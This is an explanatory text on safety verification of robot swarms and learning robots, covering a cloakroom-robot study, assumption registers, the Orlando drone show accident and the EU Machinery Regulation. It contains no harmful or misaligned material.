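Abeywickrama and colleagues applied the corroborative approach to their cloakroom robots and presented a later version of the paper at a conference in May 2025. The test arena was 3.7 m square, with a fire exit in the bottom left corner. Five robots, each 25 cm wide, started in a delivery strip along the right-hand wall. Each robot wandered at random until it found one of three carriers, drove under it and lifted it, then wandered until it reached the strip, where it put the carrier down. Each run lasted 200 seconds.

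The researchers used four versions of this task:

- A low-fidelity simulator simplifies the physics. Its robots always recognise objects correctly, and carriers vanish once a robot has delivered them. It ran 1,000 times.
- A high-fidelity simulator includes friction, gravity, collisions and more realistic noise. Carriers stay where the robots leave them, and the real robots use the same code. It ran ten times.
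- A formal model takes its probabilities from the simulators. The researchers averaged the simulated runs and calculated, for each second, how likely a robot was to be searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding something. They sorted these probabilities into five equal bands, and the model checker PRISM then searched the resulting model.
- Five trials used real robots. Cameras around the arena tracked markers on top of each robot, so errors in the robots' own sensors could not distort the measurements.

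Robots broke the rule against entering the red zone in front of the fire exit in all four versions, and they broke it for longer in the more realistic ones. In the formal model, a robot was in the red zone for 14 of the 200 seconds with low-fidelity data and for 46 with high-fidelity data. In the real trials, the average was 73 seconds, over a third of the run.

| Average time per run | High-fidelity simulation | Real robots | Ratio |
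|---|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s | 1.6 |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s | 4.0 |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s | 2.6 |

The figures from the real robots are not exact. The cameras lost sight of robots in some places, such as under carriers, and recorded positions only 79–90% of the time, with one gap of 22.8 seconds. The researchers kept one position per robot for each second, using the one recorded closest to that time, so a robot could count as being in the zone after it had left.

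Five trials are enough to show that robots sometimes enter the red zone, but five trials without a violation would have shown only that, with 95% confidence, robots enter it in fewer than 45% of runs.

The formal model takes its data from the simulators, so the four results are not independent evidence. Averaging the runs can hide a robot that blocks the exit in only one run in 1,000. The swarm also broke the limit on stationary robots, but only the low-fidelity simulation tested that limit.

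The comparison still improved the simulation. At first, the low-fidelity robots had no state for dropping off a carrier and went straight from picking one up to searching again. The designers added the missing state after the verification engineers gave them feedback.

### What to do when the versions disagree

Engineers should first make sure the simulation and the robot test measure the same thing. If the simulator records positions 50 times a second and the cameras record them once a second, the simulator will catch brief entries into a zone that the cameras miss. The starting positions, number of robots and length of the run also have to match.

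If a real robot breaks a requirement that was proved to always hold in the model, at least one of the proof's assumptions is false for that robot. The robot should stay away from people until someone finds out which one.

Conversely, the model may contain a violation that the robots never produce in trials. Engineers can then try to reproduce the counterexample by starting the real robots in the same positions and giving them the same turns. If the robots cannot follow it, the step where they diverge shows which part of the model is too pessimistic. Otherwise, the earlier trials were too few to find the problem.

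In the cloakroom, the robots broke the rule in every version, but to different degrees. These violations are enough to justify a redesign, and the researchers suggest putting a Bluetooth beacon at the fire exit so that robots can avoid the area. But the simulator can't yet predict how well a redesign would work. Engineers could correct its underestimates if they were all off by the same factor, but the ratios in the table range from 1.6 to 4.0. The largest is for two or more robots sharing the amber zone, so the simulator may be least accurate when robots meet.

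Abeywickrama and colleagues expect the difference to shrink if they average over many more trials, which would be expensive. More trials would remove differences due to chance, but not a consistent error, as there would be if real robots took longer than simulated ones to turn away from a wall. A cheaper next step would be to compare smaller quantities, such as the time a robot takes to get around another one, and correct the simulator where the real and simulated values differ. The engineers would then need new trials to test the corrected simulator, because it will fit the trials they used to correct it.

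### Keeping a register of assumptions

Testing assumptions one at a time is often cheaper than testing the whole system. Engineers can track them in an *assumption register*, which has a row for every assumption the proof relies on. Each row gives the assumption with its numerical value and unit, the test or monitor that would show it to be false, and the changes that require reverification.

Take warehouse robots A and B again. Their software learns new routes, their batteries age, and a safety filter keeps them apart. The register might look like this:

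| Assumption | Test or monitor | Reverify when |
|---|---|---|
| The robots drive only routes that have passed the model checker | Before each trip, software compares the route with the list of checked ones | Learning adds or changes a route |
| Each move between stops takes 55–65 seconds | Clock readings at every stop | Moves regularly fall outside this range |
| Each robot can brake at 1.6 m/s² | Hard stops in an empty bay with a full load and a low battery | A stop is weaker, or the robot gets heavier loads, new tyres or a new type of battery |
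| The charge at departure covers the longest permitted route | A monthly test of battery capacity, and an energy meter on each trip | Capacity falls below its limit, or a route needs more energy |
| Position messages arrive within 0.2 seconds | A time stamp on every message | The team gets new radios or more robots, or the warehouse gets new shelving |
| A and B are the only robots on the loop | A registration list, and a camera for robots that have lost power | A robot joins, leaves or breaks down |
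| The monitors work | A deliberate fault at the start of each shift | Anyone updates the monitoring software |

Each number in the register needs enough tests to support it. If 59 hard stops all reach 1.6 m/s², they show with 95% confidence only that fewer than one stop in twenty is weaker than that. The filter should therefore assume less braking than the tests measured.

The battery row shows why two changes can be harmless separately and dangerous together. Suppose a new battery stores 500 watt-hours (Wh), a robot may leave the depot with 20% charge (100 Wh), and the longest route uses 60 Wh. After two years, the battery stores only 350 Wh, so 20% is 70 Wh, which is still enough. Then the software learns a 75 Wh detour round a crowded corridor. At 20% charge, a robot with a new battery can complete it, but one with the old battery runs out of power on the way, possibly in the aisle.

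Two fixed limits, one for routes and one for batteries, could miss this. The register should therefore record the condition that connects them:

0.2 × C ≥ E

Here *C* is the battery's present capacity and *E* is the energy needed for the longest permitted route. With the 60 Wh route, a battery can stay in service until its capacity falls to 300 Wh. With the 75 Wh route, the limit rises to 375 Wh, so the two-year-old battery is no longer good enough, although the battery itself hasn't changed. Software should check this condition whenever *C* or *E* changes.

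Old batteries can affect other rows too. They may slow a robot down, so that its moves take longer, and may also weaken its braking if it brakes with its motors. It therefore helps to list every row that depends on each part, so that a failed battery test also prompts a new braking test.

Some assumptions can't be tested in practice. A filter may depend on nobody accelerating towards a robot faster than a certain rate, but no trial can show that nobody ever will. Engineers can either remove the need for the assumption by changing the design, for example by adding a fence, or record it as a risk that a named person has accepted.

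### Errors before take-off: the Orlando drone show

A register also needs rows for set-up, because a system can fail even when its plan is sound. On 21 December 2024, drones collided during a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery. The show's 500 drones were pre-programmed to follow fixed flight paths and did not learn.

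According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, about five drones did not accept their launch data at first. The crew got all 500 onto the network only about five minutes before the show, then restarted the whole fleet. Afterwards, every drone showed a green light except two, which the crew removed. But nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths, so the green lights evidently did not show whether a drone had the right plan.

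The drones rose unevenly and began to collide as they moved into their first picture. According to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), which covers the Board's final report, the crew had set the show's centre about 5 m from the right place, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. The heading was also off by about 7°, enough to move a point 100 m from the centre by about 12 m. The misalignment brought the show about 18 m closer to the spectators.

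The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over the launch site. All the errors in the table were in set-up or procedure. The last column lists checks that could have caught them.

| Error | What a proof about the flight paths would assume | A check before take-off |
|---|---|---|
| The centre of the show was about 5 m off | Each drone starts where the plan says | Compare every drone's measured position with its planned one |
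| The heading was off by about 7° | The map in the plan lines up with the park | Measure two corners of the launch grid |
| Nobody sent the final flight paths | The drones fly the paths in the proof | Have each drone send back a short code calculated from its file |
| Only 498 of 500 drones received a change to the centre | All drones use the same version | Block the launch until every drone confirms |
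| The virtual fence had a 5 m buffer instead of 1 m | The fence matches the safety plan | Lock the setting |

The company had reduced the standard buffer from 5 m to 1 m 12 days earlier, and the pilot had not updated his laptop. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone that hit the boy reached up to 66 mph before it crossed the fence. At that speed it would cover the extra 4 m in about 0.14 seconds, so the wrong buffer probably mattered much less than the 18 m shift towards the crowd.

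The pilot had flown about 300 shows in three years. After losing control of 43 drones, he let the rest finish because he thought stepping in could create further hazards. He later told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have changed the outcome. The company, Sky Elements, now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, an independent check of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings.

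A proof that the planned paths never cross could have been correct without preventing this accident, because the drones flew other paths. A learning team would have many more chances to make such mistakes. Ten warehouse robots that each install an update every day would make 3,650 installations a year. If updates fail to arrive as often as they did in Orlando (two out of 500), about 15 of them will leave a robot with an old plan.

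### Building a safety case for a swarm

The register, the proofs and the trial results are only evidence until somebody connects them to a claim. The *AERoS* process does this in six stages, which the researchers illustrate with the cloakroom:

1. Define the scope. Engineers describe the swarm, its surroundings and its hazards, such as a blocked path.
2. Set the safety requirements, then have a safety expert review them and test them in simulation.
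3. Decide what data and test conditions are necessary, including how often to simulate each kind of fault.
4. Design the robots' individual behaviour and test whether the swarm does its job.
5. Verify the behaviour against the safety requirements, with a method that suits each one.
6. Install it on the robots and test them under realistic conditions, with a way to shut down the whole swarm.

At each stage, engineers fill in an argument pattern, a template diagram that links claims to their supporting evidence. The six completed arguments together form the safety case.

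The requirements must cover failures as well as normal operation. In the cloakroom, the swarm must have no collisions above 0.5 m/s in a day without faults, and at most one in a day with faults. The 10% limit on stationary robots apparently rises to 20% in the worst case. If half the robots lose half their wheel motors, the number of stationary robots must not rise by 10% or more. These motor faults are easier to test on real or simulated robots than to describe in a formal model, whereas probabilistic model checking suits questions about how long robots stand still.

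Some requirements are assumptions about what people will do. One allows the swarm to operate only where people carry devices that let the robots locate them. It is the only listed requirement that the researchers did not validate in simulation. If a guest leaves the device in a coat pocket, the evidence about human safety might no longer apply. In a register, this requirement would need a monitor, such as a camera that counts people and compares the total with the number of devices.

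In the fire exit example, the safety case would claim that no robot ever enters the red zone, and the evidence would come from the formal model, the two simulations and the physical trials. All of this evidence contradicts the claim, so the engineers cannot complete the safety case and have to return to the design. If they add the Bluetooth beacon, they will also have to show that it is switched on and that every robot can detect it. They would then repeat the simulations and trials, because the earlier ones did not include a beacon.

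*AERoS* also includes a log of expected differences between the tests and everyday use. If something goes wrong later, the log shows whether the engineers had foreseen the relevant difference.

### Approving a system that keeps learning

A safety case describes a system at one point in time. Engineers can return to earlier stages of *AERoS* when they find a problem, but the process does not cover robots that learn individually. *AERoS* suggests combining its process with AMLAS, the machine learning guidance it is based on. But AMLAS covers components that finish training before deployment, so neither process covers a robot that still learns routes after approval.

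Repeating the whole process for every learned route would be impractical, since even five physical trials per route would take too long if the software learned a new one every day. A more realistic safety case would cover a stated range of changes. For the warehouse team, physical trials would establish the limits for braking, battery capacity and radio delay, and an automatic check would then test whether each new route stays within them. The safety case would have to show that this check is reliable.

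The range has to include the conditions a new route could lead to. Suppose the robots can brake at 1.6 m/s² on a level floor, and the software learns a route down a 5° ramp. Gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.85 m/s², to 0.75 m/s², so the stopping distance from 2 m/s grows from 1.25 m to about 2.7 m. On a 10° slope, the robot could not stop at all. The cloakroom requirements allow slopes of up to 20°, so checking only the order of the stops on a route would miss a serious hazard.

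Aviation rules raise a similar problem. *AERoS* lists a concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency among the existing guidance on machine learning, but notes that none of it addresses swarms. In the United States, a pilot normally needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration granted one for the Orlando show, where one pilot was in command of the fleet. By comparison, the cloakroom requirements give each trained person only 5 to 20 robots to monitor. One pilot may be enough for drones that fly preset paths and are set up correctly, but drones that change their own paths could need attention at any moment.

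European law will soon deal directly with some learning machines. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed the date from 14 January. Manufacturers will have no transition period in which they can choose between the two, as the testing company TÜV NORD explains in *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Machines placed on the market up to 19 January must meet the directive.

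The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the list of machinery that needs a stricter assessment now includes safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Taylor Wessing (2023), another law firm, says manufacturers of machines in Part A of that list must use one of several more comprehensive procedures. One of these starts with an EU type-examination, in which an independent body examines the design.

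On this description, the stricter procedure applies if the learning part performs a safety function, such as avoiding collisions. A robot that learns routes while a fixed filter prevents collisions might therefore be exempt. A manufacturer would have to confirm this reading before relying on it, especially if the learned routes affect safety, as with the ramp.

The Regulation also defines a "substantial modification", and Baker McKenzie says those who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. According to Taylor Wessing, a change can count as substantial even if a simple protective device would make the machine safe again. A manufacturer that adds a safety filter after a risky update might therefore still need a new assessment.
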